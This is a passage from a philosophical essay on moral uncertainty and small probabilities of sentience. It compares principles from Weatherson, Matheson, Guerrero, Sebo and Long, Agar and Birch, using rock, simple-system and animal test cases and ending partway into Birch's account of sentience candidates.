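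Weatherson's explanation concerns motives. Martha doesn't value the cow's interests above her dinner and, since she is right about meat, she doesn't have to. Her only reason to order the tofu would be a wish to do the right thing, whatever that turns out to be. Weatherson finds this wish perverse. He follows Michael Smith, who wrote that good people care about things like honesty, justice and their friends' welfare, and that caring only about doing what is right, under that description, is a fetish. A good person dives into a river because a child is drowning, and doesn't also need to think that rescuing children is right. This view is common. Lerm (2024), in *What is moral fetishism?*, reports that the Kantian account, on which people earn moral praise by doing an act because it is right, has recently been replaced by one on which they earn it by responding to what makes the act right.

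Weatherson supports this with a case about self-interest. Bob gets no enjoyment from visual art. A colleague has told him that appreciating beauty is part of what makes a life go well, whether or not one enjoys it. Bob is nearly sure that this is false, and in the story he is right. He passes a gallery and doesn't go in. Weatherson thinks Bob is perfectly rational, although a visit would be almost no trouble and might, for all he knows, improve his life a good deal. If Bob may ignore his small doubt about what is good for him, Weatherson sees no reason why Martha can't ignore her small doubt about what is right.

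Weatherson also has an answer to Frank's case. A dean has a duty to take his committee's advice seriously, whatever individuals should do about moral risk. Beyond that, if the four dissenters know something about the effects of plan A that Frank doesn't, he is running an ordinary factual risk, like Carla. Otherwise, they merely hold a philosophical theory that he doesn't share, and Weatherson thinks Frank may disregard them.

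Another of his arguments targets a stricter rule than Moller's, that it is wrong to do what might be wrong when a definitely permissible option is available. Suppose a diner is sure of this rule, sure that eating vegetables is permissible, and nearly sure that eating meat is. If she knows she has these beliefs, she can infer from the rule that eating meat would be wrong for her, so she can't remain nearly sure that it is permissible. The rule therefore makes an ordinary state of doubt incoherent. Moller's view avoids this problem because a person can consistently be unsure whether eating meat is wrong and sure that this uncertainty gives her some reason not to eat it.

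Andrew Sepielli replies to the charge of fetishism in *Moral Uncertainty and Fetishistic Motivation* (2016). He argues that a cautious person can be moved by the cow's interests themselves. If Martha has some credence that they matter, she may be somewhat motivated to protect them, though less than if she were sure. In the same way, someone can drive to a shop that she thinks may be closed because she wants to shop there. Even if caution did require a concern for rightness as such, Sepielli sees nothing wrong with relying on that concern when unsure and acting directly from concern for others when sure. He also denies that a bad motive would show that a rule is false. It may reduce the credit a person deserves for an act, but it doesn't settle whether she ought to do it.

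Hicks replies differently in *Moral Hedging and Responding to Reasons*. She accepts for the sake of argument that people earn moral credit only by responding to genuine moral reasons, but she thinks that uncertainty can supply such reasons. Not knowing what is right makes it hard to do right on purpose, just as not knowing where the grocery store is makes it hard to get there on purpose. Either kind of ignorance is an obstacle, which gives people a reason to remove it or, if they can't, to find the best way around it. When one option is morally safe, choosing it may be the best way around moral ignorance.

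Sepielli's first reply seems to me the most relevant to beings that may be sentient, because it describes how people ordinarily behave.

Someone who steps around a beetle in case it can feel is usually thinking about the beetle, and wouldn't describe herself as trying to comply with morality.

### Is doubt about a rock moral or factual?

Weatherson's objection applies only to doubts about morality. He contrasts a driver who runs red lights, knowing that people matter but not whether she will hit one, with a meat-eater who knows that her dinner requires killing a cow but is unsure how much cows matter. At first sight, someone walking on gravel resembles the meat-eater, since she knows exactly what she is walking on but is unsure of its moral status.

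But she may be unsure of its status only because she doesn't know whether it feels anything. Hicks distinguishes two sources of moral uncertainty. One is doubt about a descriptive matter, as when someone doesn't know whether she may shoot at a target because she doesn't know whether anyone is standing near it. The other is doubt about which moral theory is true, which may leave her unsure whether she may tell a lie. A walker who is certain that severe pain matters wherever it occurs, and wonders only whether stones feel any, has the first kind of doubt.

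Consciousness arguably isn't an ordinary fact like the position of a bystander, because a person could know everything about a rock's physical structure and still wonder whether it had experiences. Moller would treat the two kinds of doubt alike, since his argument covers mistakes about "our moral and related metaphysical beliefs". Weatherson's concession about whether cows have souls, a question at least as metaphysical as whether rocks feel pain, suggests that he would treat doubt about consciousness as factual. He grants that someone acts immorally if they believe that killing is wrong because it destroys a soul, think there is a non-trivial chance that cows have souls, and eat meat anyway. He also grants that nothing in his paper helps to answer an argument of this kind.

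Weatherson's objection would still apply to some doubts about rocks. Suppose a walker is sure that stones feel nothing but gives some credence to the view that parts of the natural world have moral standing without minds. Her doubt is purely moral, and Weatherson would tell her to ignore it. The same goes for someone who wonders whether a rock would matter morally if it were conscious but had no good or bad experiences. In the three test cases, though, the figures are stipulated chances of sentience, so the doubt is factual for anyone who already accepts that suffering matters.

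A critic who wants to exclude rocks therefore gets little help from Weatherson. If the chance that a rock feels pain is a factual risk, the walker should treat it as Carla should treat the chance of arsenic. Carla may not use the unmarked bottle, but she may surely use a sealed bag of sugar from a shop, despite the minute chance that it is poisoned. Moller could say that her reason to avoid the sugar is real but far too weak to matter, while others would say that so small a risk gives her no reason at all.

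## Matheson: caution only where the risk of serious wrong is significant

A cook who opens a sealed bag of sugar isn't in any real doubt about whether it is poisoned. Matheson (2016), in *Moral Caution and the Epistemology of Disagreement*, makes real doubt the test for when caution is a duty, so he never has to multiply a tiny probability by anything. His principle, which he calls Moral Caution, applies to a person who has already considered whether an act would be wrong. She should not do it if both of these conditions hold:

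1. As a matter of good reasoning, she ought either to believe that the act is a serious moral wrong or to suspend judgement about whether it is.
2. She knows that refraining from the act is not wrong.

Suspending judgement means neither believing nor disbelieving a claim that one has considered. Condition 1 concerns the attitude a person ought to have, whatever attitude she in fact has. In *Applying Moral Caution in the Face of Disagreement*, Matheson gives the example of Ted, who believes that eating meat is permissible but knows how controversial the question is. Ted meets the condition even if he keeps his belief, because the justified attitude for him would be to suspend judgement. Not knowing that an act is harmless is not enough to meet the condition, since someone can fall a little short of knowledge and still have good grounds for believing that the act is harmless.

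Matheson's main illustration is a case called Car Crusher. Vlad is operating a car compactor at a junkyard when Lola screams that her daughter has climbed into the car he is loading. Marco says he hasn't seen the girl but is quite sure she isn't inside. Vlad should suspend judgement about where she is, and therefore about whether crushing the car would be a serious wrong. He also knows that there is nothing wrong with waiting. So he must not crush the car until he has checked, even if it is empty. Matheson adds a second operator, Uri, who has his own remote control and may crush the same car because he knows the girl isn't there.

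In the earlier paper, Matheson imagines people who are enjoying throwing things onto a bonfire when a crate arrives marked "living organisms". They can't see inside, and it might hold cacti, rabbits or a child. It would be wrong to burn it yet. If they open it and find diseased cacti that ought to be burnt as soon as possible, they may then burn it, although the contents are the same as before. Matheson thinks they were right to look first even if the disease spread in the meantime.

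### Lockhart's principle and the rock

Matheson contrasts his view with a stricter principle, which he calls Moral Risk Minimalism and draws from Ted Lockhart's *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000). It forbids any act when an alternative is more likely to be morally right. If one act is 89% likely to be permissible and another is 93% likely, choosing the first is wrong under this principle.

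The rock objection succeeds against this principle. Suppose a detour around each of the three test cases is certainly permissible, and the only possible wrong in walking straight on is causing pain. The walker then gets these verdicts:

| | Rock | Simple system | Animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that treading on it is permissible | At least 99.9999999999% | At least 99.95% | At least 95% |
| Moral Risk Minimalism | Detour | Detour | Detour |
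| Moral Caution, if 89% is safe enough | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict |

Moral Risk Minimalism would require a detour around the rock even if it took an hour, because it ranks options only by how likely they are to be right. This requirement is absurd, but it doesn't leave us unable to act.

Lockhart's own position is subtler than this. Weatherson's review, *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences, by Ted Lockhart*, gives the main principle much as Matheson does, then describes several amendments. Under one of them, if moral rightness comes in degrees, people should maximise the expected rightness of what they do. The walker could then step on the rock, as she could under the expected value principle, provided that her ten seconds have some value.

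Moral Caution avoids the absurd verdict about the rock, but on these figures it protects none of the three. It therefore distinguishes the animal from the rock no better than Moral Risk Minimalism, which protects all three.

### How much risk is enough?

In his 2021 paper, Matheson says that an act with an 89% chance of being permissible isn't risky enough for his principle to forbid. He adds in a note that there is no clear and uncontroversial way to translate credences into belief, disbelief and suspended judgement. He assumes that 89% is above any threshold for suspending judgement, but doesn't say where the threshold is, and in 2016 he declined to supply a translation. His example therefore treats an 11% risk as too small to require caution, but doesn't show that caution begins at 11%.

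Even as an example, the 89% figure is hard to reconcile with the junkyard case. Suppose nobody screams, but the owner's records show that one car in twenty arrives with a child asleep inside. Crushing the next car without looking would be monstrous, although the act is 95% likely to harm nobody. It would still be reckless if only one car in two thousand held a child, because looking through the window takes a few seconds. If 89% is safe enough, neither act violates Moral Caution.

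Matheson could appeal to his own caveat here. Some philosophers think that long odds alone never justify outright belief. On their view, someone holding one of a million lottery tickets shouldn't believe, before the draw, that it will lose. Vlad might likewise have to suspend judgement about the next car, even at one in twenty. But if odds alone can't justify belief, they can't justify the belief that a stone with a one-in-a-trillion chance of sentience feels nothing, so the rock is a problem again. Matheson needs a reason to take the risk seriously for the car but not for the rock, and probability alone won't provide one at these levels.

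Restricting caution to large risks protects Matheson from objections to stricter principles. Weatherson's Martha, who orders steak, is almost certain that eating meat is permissible. Matheson replies that someone who is justifiably that sure doesn't meet his first condition. In *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, Harman (2015) imagines a person who believes she has a minor moral duty to do something but has a small credence that doing it would be deeply wrong. Harman argues that if the act is required, she should do it despite her doubts. Moral Caution doesn't require her to refrain, because her credence in serious wrongdoing is small and, if the act is required, she can't know that refraining is permissible.

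Matheson disagrees with Weatherson about purely moral doubt. In one of his cases, an airline refunds Trina's fare to make up for a dreadful journey, and she wonders whether she may still claim the fare from her employer. She and a friend agree on all the facts but not on whether claiming it would be wrong. Matheson thinks that if she should suspend judgement on that question, she shouldn't submit the claim. He denies that this makes a fetish of morality. If taking excessive moral risks is itself wrong, someone who avoids an act because it is too morally risky is responding to what makes it wrong.

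### Two protections against paralysis

The first protection is a presumption of innocence for acts, which Matheson considers plausible. Someone with no reason to think an act wrong and no reason to think it permissible should believe that it isn't a serious wrong. She should suspend judgement only if she has some positive reason to think it is one, and equally strong reasons on the other side. Matheson makes this point in reply to a reviewer, who worried that Moral Caution presumes acts guilty. If people had to suspend judgement whenever they had no reasons either way, the principle would forbid a great many harmless acts.

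Matheson's demand for a positive reason helps with the rock more than the 89% figure does. Our inability to prove that a stone feels nothing is not a positive reason to think it feels something. Lola's scream, the owner's records and the label on the crate are all positive reasons. The simple system is less clear. It backs away from damage, as creatures in pain often do, and a walker might count this as a weak reason that others easily outweigh. The demand is much looser than the tests some writers propose for evidence of sentience, because an argument or an expert's testimony could meet it.

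Matheson doesn't defend the presumption of innocence at length, and it is less obviously right for beings than for acts. A critic might say that a strange creature deserves the benefit of the doubt until someone has examined it, but anyone who applied that rule to everything would have to give gravel the benefit of the doubt too.

The other protection is that the principle applies only when the person knows that refraining is permissible. Matheson's example is cancer research on animals. Many experts think it wrong to use sentient creatures merely as means to human benefit, and many others think it would be seriously wrong to abandon research that might save human lives, so people run a serious moral risk whether they continue the research or stop. Moral Caution therefore neither forbids nor requires it. Matheson compares this with the precautionary principle, the policy of guarding against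 possible harms before science has established them. John Harris and Søren Holm object that following that policy can itself cause more harm. Matheson avoids this objection by asking for caution only when people know that refraining is permissible.

This second protection requires only that the walker know an alternative is permissible, and Matheson thinks knowledge is compatible with some chance of error. A principle that required certainty would never apply. If stones have a minute chance of suffering, planks presumably do too, so the walker can't be certain that using the boardwalk is permissible, and the same is true of every other alternative. Matheson gives the example of vegetarianism. A few philosophers have argued against it, and he grants that the majority who think it permissible are fallible, but he still says we know that it is permissible not to eat meat.

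So he does let people disregard small doubts about the cautious option. It would be strange to disregard a one-in-a-trillion chance that planks suffer but take the same chance seriously for gravel.

### Disagreement and the animal

Both papers rely on expert disagreement to show that people ought to suspend judgement more often than they do. Matheson distinguishes full consensus, partial consensus and "disarray", in which expert opinion is too scattered for any view to dominate. If 98 out of 100 dentists recommend flossing, we should believe them. In a case he adapts from David Christensen, eleven colleagues split a restaurant bill and work out the shares in their heads. Five get $33, four get $27 and two get $31. They are about equally reliable, so nobody should insist on their own figure. If nine had agreed on $37 and one had said $39, it would be reasonable to think that the one had made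 a mistake.

Matheson thinks expert opinion about eating meat resembles the first bill, while opinion about not eating it resembles the second. He concludes that eating animals for pleasure is wrong in most situations. For this, he doesn't have to show that animals have rights or that the vegetarians are correct.

The same reasoning might cover the animal in the third test case, since experts dispute whether it can feel pain. But if half the experts think it feels pain, the walker can hardly justify a credence of one in twenty. If nineteen experts in twenty think it feels nothing, her credence may be reasonable, but then she should side with the majority. If every expert gives the animal a 5% chance of feeling pain, they don't disagree about it. For real animals, then, expert disagreement is mostly a reason to think one in twenty is too low.

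Moral Caution could also cover the animal without any change to the one-in-twenty figure. Experts could agree on that chance of pain and still disagree about whether it is seriously wrong to run the risk to save ten seconds. Moral Caution concerns the wrongness of the act, so a wide split on that question would be enough for the walker to suspend judgement, and she would have to take the detour. Hardly any ethicist thinks it seriously wrong to tread on a stone. Matheson can therefore separate the animal from the rock, but he does so by relying on ethicists' views about small risks, and ethicists can't use his principle to form those views.

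### Whether smaller risks may be ignored

Matheson stresses that Moral Caution can only narrow the range of permissible acts, so an act it doesn't forbid may still be wrong. Stepping on the animal when the risk is one in twenty, for example, may comply with Moral Caution but violate another principle. Someone could accept Moral Caution for large risks and either weigh smaller ones against the burden of avoiding them, as Moller does, or ignore them. Matheson finds it implausible to forbid an act just because another is slightly safer, but he doesn't say that a slight risk is no reason at all to avoid an act.

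Matheson also doesn't discuss slight risks when he replies to critics at the end of the 2016 paper. The objections he considers are that philosophy has no real experts, that his view of disagreement is controversial and so undermines itself, and that his principle makes people morally spineless. The third bears indirectly on rocks. Matheson imagines a society in which the best-placed judges are evenly divided about whether interracial marriage is seriously wrong. His principle seems to forbid a man who knows this, and knows that staying single is permissible, from marrying the woman he loves. Matheson is prepared to accept that an impoverished intellectual setting can deprive people of options they would otherwise have.

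By the same logic, if half of all experts came to believe that rocks suffer, Moral Caution would forbid stepping on them whenever people knew of a permissible alternative. The principle excludes rocks only because of current evidence and opinion.

Matheson (2021) also offers a weaker version, which applies only if refraining has no significant moral cost for the agent. Giving up a loving marriage is such a cost, so the weaker version doesn't require it. Under the original version, a person who ought to suspend judgement and knows that she may refrain must refrain, however much it inconveniences her. Moral Caution is thus less strict than the expected value calculation about small risks, but can be stricter about large ones.

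### Guerrero: "Don't Know, Don't Kill"

Matheson compares his principle with an earlier one from Alexander Guerrero's *Don't Know, Don't Kill* (2007). In Guerrero's example, Douglas is thinking of killing a pig for dinner. He tries hard but can't decide whether the pig has a moral status that would make this wrong. He has other food that he would enjoy, but he kills the pig anyway because he likes the taste. Guerrero thinks Douglas is to blame, even if pigs turn out not to have that status. His principle is that someone who knows that she doesn't know whether a living organism has significant moral status is blameworthy for killing it, unless she believes that something of substantial moral significance compels her to.

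The principle is narrower than Matheson's because it covers only killing, but it can apply even when no alternative is known to be permissible. It also has more trouble with slight doubts, because a person can be fairly sure of something without knowing it. Guerrero considers someone who is 95% confident that trees lack significant moral status. She doesn't know that they lack it, so under the principle she seems blameworthy for using paper. He then imagines a "hyper-vigilant" person who has such doubts about bacteria, bricks and trucks. Bricks aren't alive, but he suggests a parallel principle about destroying things, and another, "Don't Know, Don't Injure", about doing what would hurt a thing if it could feel pain. This last principle applies directly to the walker on the gravel.

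One fix is to blame only people who are less than about 0.8 confident. That would clear the paper user and anyone who treads on the animal while 0.95 confident that it feels nothing. It also has the same problem as Matheson's 89%. Guerrero rightly says that nobody should drive if they are at most 0.8 confident of not hitting anyone, but 0.95 isn't confident enough either.

Guerrero doesn't rely on the repair, because it can't help with people who are very unsure about bricks. He accepts that they are blameworthy if they keep smashing bricks for no good reason, because they ignore what they believe may be a moral reason to stop. The rest of us aren't that unsure about bricks. He finds doubt about the status of pigs, octopuses and fetuses quite reasonable, but doubt about dust, rocks, carrots and cars quite unreasonable.

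Whether a doubt is reasonable is a separate question from how large it is. A careful driver has a tiny but reasonable doubt about whether she will hit someone today, while the hyper-vigilant person has a large doubt about bricks that Guerrero thinks makes little sense.

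## Ignoring probabilities below a fixed threshold

Someone who uses a probability threshold ignores every possibility whose probability is below a set number and weighs the rest as usual. She considers only how small the probability is, so she can leave bricks out without deciding whether doubt about them is reasonable. Ben reasons this way about gravel.

### From a coin game to a number

The idea of ignoring very small probabilities comes from the St Petersburg paradox, an old puzzle about gambling. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads. She wins 2 ducats if that happens on the first toss, 4 if it takes two tosses, 8 if it takes three, and so on. Each extra toss halves the probability and doubles the prize, so every possible length of game adds 1 ducat to the expected value. There is no limit to the number of tosses, so the expected value is infinite, yet hardly anyone would pay even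 a hundred ducats to play. To resolve the paradox, Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714 that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and assumed to be zero" (the philosopher Bradley Monton's translation, quoted in Wikipedia's *Nicolausian discounting*).

Following that advice requires a number. In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon proposed one in ten thousand. He took it from mortality tables, which put a 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day at about that figure. Men of that age don't fear dying within the day, so Buffon concluded that a chance this small counts for nothing in practice. With his threshold, the coin game is worth about 13 ducats. The longest game that still counts is 13 tosses, which has a chance of 1 in 8,192, since the chance falls to 1 in 16,384 for 14 tosses.

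Condorcet also started from risks of death that people disregard, but arrived at a different threshold, 1 in 144,768. In the twentieth century the mathematician Émile Borel set the threshold for events in an individual's life at one in a million, roughly a Parisian's chance of dying in a traffic accident on a given day. He used much lower thresholds, down to 10⁻⁵⁰, for events that might happen anywhere on earth or in the universe.

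In *Modernizing Cournot's Principle*, Shafer (2024) counts Condorcet and Borel among the supporters of a related idea, that events of high probability are practically certain. But a person can be practically certain that something won't happen and still give it weight. For example, most homeowners insure their house against fire even though they are practically certain that it won't burn down this year.

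Barrington lists about twenty works that endorse some form of discounting, from the eighteenth century onwards. Two recent ones have most influenced how philosophers state the view. Nicholas J. J. Smith revived it in 2014 without naming a specific threshold. He proposed that every decision has some threshold above zero, which can differ between decisions, and that a person may rationally ignore any outcome less likely than that. He argued that no practical task requires unlimited precision. A carpenter cutting a shelf works to some tolerance, and a person making a decision may do the same.

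In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton (2019) argues that we should discount very small probabilities to zero, whatever is at stake, while Smith says only that we may. Smith's view therefore allows both Ana and Ben to be rational, since Ana may either count the small chance or ignore it, but on Monton's view she is mistaken to count it.

Monton defends ignoring tiny probabilities by arguing that people who always maximise expected value will very probably end up poor and "on death's door", and needlessly so. They would pay any price for the coin game. They would also give in to "Pascal's Mugging", in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises a reward so vast that even a minute chance he is honest makes handing it over the better bet. This is a good reason to worry about acting on tiny chances of enormous values. It is a weaker reason to ignore the possible pain of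 one stone, because that pain would be bad but not enormous, and the walker's ten seconds already outweigh the small chance of it.

Monton describes the right threshold as "subjective within reason". Sebo and Long (2023), who credit him with cataloguing the proposals, write in *Moral consideration for AI systems by 2030* that philosophers generally set it between one in ten thousand and one in ten quadrillion. The upper end is Buffon's figure. Borel's cosmic figure is far below the lower end, though he was asking when to treat an event as impossible.

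The two ends of that range differ by a factor of a trillion. Lowering the threshold from one in ten thousand to one in ten quadrillion only raises the price of the coin game from 13 ducats to 53, but it changes whether we ignore the rock. The rock's one-in-a-trillion chance of being sentient is below Buffon's threshold but above the lowest one.

### What a threshold has going for it

People seem to ignore tiny risks all the time, and we don't think they're careless. In *Summary*, an outline of a paper on tiny probabilities by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, Francis gives the example of walking to the shops. A car might kill you on the way, but it would be "unreasonably timid" to stay at home and run out of toilet paper.

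The example supports the threshold less than it seems to. Ana would go to the shops too, because groceries are worth more to her than a very small reduction in her risk of death. To support a threshold, the example would need a risk that people could avoid without giving anything up, but still saw no reason to avoid. If two equally pleasant routes led to the shop and one had slightly less traffic, most people would probably see that as a small reason to take it.

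Buffon's case has a similar weakness. A man of 56 may ignore the chance that he will die tomorrow because he can't do anything about it, rather than because one in ten thousand is too small to care about. If a cheap pill removed the risk, he would be wise to take it every morning, since a daily chance of one in ten thousand adds up to more than three in a hundred over a year. He is also ignoring a risk to himself, and people may be entitled to neglect their own safety in ways that would be wrong with an animal's.

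Seat belts are also an awkward case for a fixed threshold. The chance that a belt will save someone's life on a particular drive is far below one in ten thousand, yet people think it sensible to wear one. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, a post on an online forum, treats the belt as a way of reducing a person's overall risk. It accepts that belts are sensible but denies that they justify arbitrary sacrifices for a one-in-a-million chance of a very large benefit. That seems right, but the size of the risk then depends on how many journeys we count together.

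A better argument for the threshold is that people need some way to discard possibilities, because nobody can list everything that might follow from crossing a yard, let alone weigh it all. Applying a threshold still requires estimating probabilities, but the estimates can be very rough. A walker who can't say whether the chance that a rock can suffer is one in a billion or one in a trillion can still be confident that it is below one in a thousand.

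Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* separates low objective chances, such as those in a lottery, from low credences that reflect a person's uncertainty about what the world is like. We know the odds of a lottery exactly, but our evidence about unlikely hypotheses is usually too coarse to give them any definite probability. Rethink Priorities argues that this is sometimes a good reason to round them down to zero. Doubt about rocks is plainly of this second kind, since no experiment or theory gives us grounds to put the probability that a rock can suffer at one in a trillion rather than one in a quadrillion. On this argument, though, the rock is excluded because the evidence is poor, and the low probability is only a sign of that.

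The threshold's most distinctive advantage is that it blocks absurd demands however high the stakes are. Ana walks over the rock because the detour is a million times worse than the expected harm. If she came to believe that the rock's pain would be ten million times worse than she had assumed, she would have to go round. Ben wouldn't, because he ignores a chance this small however bad the pain would be.

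A fixed threshold creates formal problems. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, calls the rule very intuitive but notes that, applied literally, it ignores every outcome of a game with enough equally likely prizes. Both *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) and Barrington argue that such problems are hard to fix.

### One in a thousand

Writers on uncertain minds most often cite a threshold of one in a thousand, which is higher than any figure in the range above. Sebo and Long defended it in their paper as the threshold for a "non-negligible" chance, and Sebo used it again in his 2025 book. They argue that if an act has a non-negligible chance of gravely harming someone against their will, that chance counts against the act, though other considerations may outweigh it. A being with a non-negligible chance of being conscious has a non-negligible chance of being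 someone we can harm. They conclude that we have a duty to consider whether our acts might harm it.

Sebo and Long imagine three particle colliders that might create a black hole that swallows the planet. The chance is one in a thousand for the first, one in a hundred for the second, and one in a quintillion for the third. People who multiply chances by harms will think the second is ten times worse than the first, while some defenders of precaution will treat the two alike. People who use a threshold may ignore the third, but others may not. Sebo and Long leave these disputes open. They assume only that a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying the planet deserves some weight, which everyone should accept.

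They chose a high threshold, one in a thousand, to be "generous to skeptics", so that nobody could accuse them of rigging the argument. They think the actual threshold is "much lower than 0.1%", and they call one in ten thousand a more plausible standard. It is therefore a misreading to cite them as a reason to ignore the simple system, with its chance of one in two thousand.

The simple system might pass even Sebo and Long's stricter test, which is about consciousness, because it is at least as likely to be conscious as to be sentient. If nothing feels good or bad to it in half of the possibilities in which it is conscious, its chance of being conscious is exactly one in a thousand. Sebo and Long treat consciousness as a stand-in for moral standing partly because they expect the step from no experience to some experience to be much harder than from neutral experience to pleasant or painful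 experience.

They also distinguish the chance that a being has moral standing from the chance that an act will harm it. Suppose a being has one chance in forty of having moral standing, and an act has one chance in forty of harming it if it does. The chance that the act harms a being with moral standing is then 1/40 × 1/40, or one in 1,600. Someone with a threshold of one in a thousand might be allowed to ignore that harm, but she still has to consider the being. For the animal in the third test case, the same threshold lets her ignore any act with less than one chance in fifty of hurting it if it is sentient.

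### Should the threshold depend on the stakes?

It seems wrong to ignore a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying the world but fine to ignore the same chance of stubbing a toe, which suggests that the threshold should be lower when more is at stake. Sebo and Long, following Monton, reply in a note that the values we give to outcomes already reflect this difference. A small chance of stubbing a toe may not justify the effort of walking around the couch, but it may justify taking an equally direct path that avoids the risk.

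This explains the toe well but works less well for grave harms, because the value of an outcome makes no difference once its probability is below the threshold. With a threshold of one in a thousand, a collider that had one chance in two thousand of destroying the planet would count as no worse than a harmless one. Sebo and Long could hardly accept that, since they write that we would want to know about a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a collider killing us all. Most people would also refuse to board an airliner if one flight in two thousand crashed. One in a thousand may be a probability that everyone has to take into account, but it is far too high as a general threshold for ignoring anything less likely.

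A sliding threshold would deal with the collider and the airliner, but it would lose the firmness that made a threshold attractive. If the threshold falls in exact proportion to the harm, so that a harm ten times as bad counts at a tenth of the probability, the rule amounts to ignoring any expected harm below a certain size. Anyone who could make the rock's possible pain sound terrible enough would then bring the rock back into the calculation. A defender could let the threshold fall more slowly, or stop it at some minimum, but would then have to justify that choice as well as the threshold itself.

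### How quickly small chances multiply

A claim's probability can exceed a threshold even when every premise in the argument for it is doubtful. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) argues that there is a "realistic, non-negligible possibility" that some AI systems will be moral patients in the near future. One of its arguments for this has three premises: that consciousness is enough for moral patienthood, that certain computational features are enough for consciousness, and that some near-future systems will have those features.

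Suppose a reader gives the first claim a 25% chance, and each later claim a 25% chance if the ones before it are true. The chance that all three are true is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or about 1.6%. Although she thinks each claim is probably false, her final figure is still more than fifteen times one in a thousand. Because of the possibility they describe, Long and colleagues say that AI companies should acknowledge the issue, look for evidence in their systems and prepare policies for treating those systems with appropriate concern. They don't claim that any system is or will be conscious.

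With three equally doubtful steps, the reader would have to give each a probability below 10% to bring the combined probability below one in a thousand. To reach the rock's one in a trillion, she would have to give each a probability of one in ten thousand. A figure that low therefore requires great confidence that the rock feels nothing, and merely finding the idea silly isn't enough to justify it.

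### The test cases at different thresholds

The table shows whether each of the three test cases gets any weight, using its chance of being sentient.

| Threshold | Rock (one in a trillion) | Simple system (one in 2,000) | Animal (one in 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in ten | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored |
| One in a thousand | Ignored | Ignored | Counts |
| One in ten thousand | Ignored | Counts | Counts |
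| One in a million | Ignored | Counts | Counts |
| One in ten quadrillion | Counts | Counts | Counts |

The verdict on the animal changes only at a threshold of one in twenty, much higher than any of these writers proposes. Any threshold between one in two thousand and one in a trillion excludes the rock and includes the other two. This range is so wide that a defender who wants this result does not need to choose an exact number. The choice matters for the simple system, which a threshold above one in two thousand would exclude.

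A possibility can count and still be outweighed. Ana gives some weight to the chance that the rock can suffer but still walks over it, while she goes around the simple system and the animal. Someone who makes the same trade-offs but first discards every chance below one in a thousand also walks over the rock and around the animal, but steps on the simple system. People usually propose a threshold to deal with things like rocks. At ordinary stakes, though, it doesn't change how the rock is treated, and it removes protection from something five hundred million times as likely to suffer.

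With a threshold of one in ten thousand, she and Ana would agree about all three. So the threshold either makes no difference to the walker or changes the wrong case. A defender can reply that the threshold is useful for resisting demands based on extreme harms or vast numbers of stones, and was never meant for single steps at ordinary stakes.

### Who says what is significant?

Danaher objected that ignoring insignificant risks requires someone to decide which risks are significant. None of the methods above answers this objection very well. Buffon's method relies on which risks people already disregard, but they may disregard a risk because they can't avoid it or because it falls on someone else. Choosing a threshold because it excludes rocks and includes animals gives the right verdicts but can't justify them, since anyone who was unsure about rocks would be just as unsure about the threshold.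 Calling the threshold subjective within reason leaves a trillionfold range, and the figures within it that best serve the interests of a farmer, a builder and an insect might all differ.

Danaher's alternative, which he credits to Agar's *How to Treat Machines that Might Have Minds* (2019), was to let each person's own credences decide. This seems to give confident sceptics an easy excuse. A man who is sure that lobsters feel nothing would, by his own credences, take no moral risk in boiling them alive, though a less certain neighbour would.

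Agar says that rational credences should inform how we treat a being that might have a mind, and he argues that it isn't rational to be sure when informed people disagree. Credences of 0 and 1 "can be fun for philosophers to express", he writes, but they show overconfidence about a disputed question. He is suspicious even of someone who claims to have proved by logic alone that no computer could have a mind, because whether computers have minds is a question about the world. He also asks sceptics to remember that later philosophers may find better arguments and condemn how the sceptics acted.

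Agar's main example is Alex, a machine that converses as well as a person and seems to want to go on existing. Its maker wants to dismantle it for parts. She gives a credence of 0.7 to an argument that machines can't think, which leaves a 0.3 chance that dismantling Alex would be like murder. Agar compares her to a restaurateur who prepares ten plates of pasta, poisons three, and serves a customer one at random. The customer will probably be fine, but the act is still immoral. Agar adds that a credence of 0.7 is enough for a philosopher to argue in a seminar that machines can't think. So people who sound like confident sceptics may have plenty of doubt, and if they do, they can't dismiss the chance that machines think as too small to matter.

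A sceptic who has good grounds for a tiny credence is in a different position. In a note, Agar suggests that 0.001 might be an appropriate credence that a tree suffers when it is cut down, and that people who fell trees can generally ignore so small a possibility. Sebo and Long say that a being must get some consideration at that same figure. The two positions may be closer than they sound, since a forester could settle the question once, as the walker does with stones.

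The pasta example shows the problem with a fixed threshold. A restaurateur who poisoned one plate in a thousand, or even one in a million, would also be acting monstrously. Poisoning a plate benefits nobody, so nothing can outweigh even a small risk to the customer, whereas felling a tree provides timber. Agar's two verdicts make sense together if the forester has a benefit to weigh against the risk and the restaurateur doesn't. If 0.001 were too small to count, both would be free to go ahead.

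The sceptic's remaining way out depends on how much reasonable people can differ about a being's chance of consciousness. Sebo and Long speak of that chance "given the evidence", which rules out a credence that someone adopts because it suits him, but two careful people could still look at the same device and settle on one in 900 and one in 1,100. With a threshold of one in a thousand, the first would have to take account of the device and the second could ignore it, whereas under the proportional rule their duties would be almost the same.

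Such a sharp threshold also rewards bias in people who profit from using nonhumans. If someone lowers his estimate of the chance that a creature is sentient from one in 900 to one in 1,100, the proportional rule reduces the weight he must give its interests by less than a fifth, but a threshold between the two figures lets him ignore them completely. Other people often can't show that his estimate is too low, because for many creatures and devices they can't tell what probability the evidence supports to within a factor of ten. This is one reason Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, asks whether the evidence makes sentience a realistic possibility and doesn't set a numerical threshold.

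## Requiring evidence before a being counts

In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2024) explains how a test of evidence could replace a numerical threshold. He opens with the case of Kate Bainbridge, who developed inflammation of the brain and spinal cord at 26 and was unresponsive for about five months. Her doctors presumed she was unconscious, so nobody explained her feeding tube to her. After she recovered, she described holding her breath to escape the pain of suction through her mouth. Birch concludes that nobody should presume sentience is absent where it could realistically be present.

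He writes mainly about the policies of governments, hospitals, laboratories and farms rather than personal choices. His framework applies more directly to a law on quarrying than to someone's decision to walk across a yard.

### Sentience candidates

Birch calls a being a sentience candidate if there is a body of evidence that meets two conditions:

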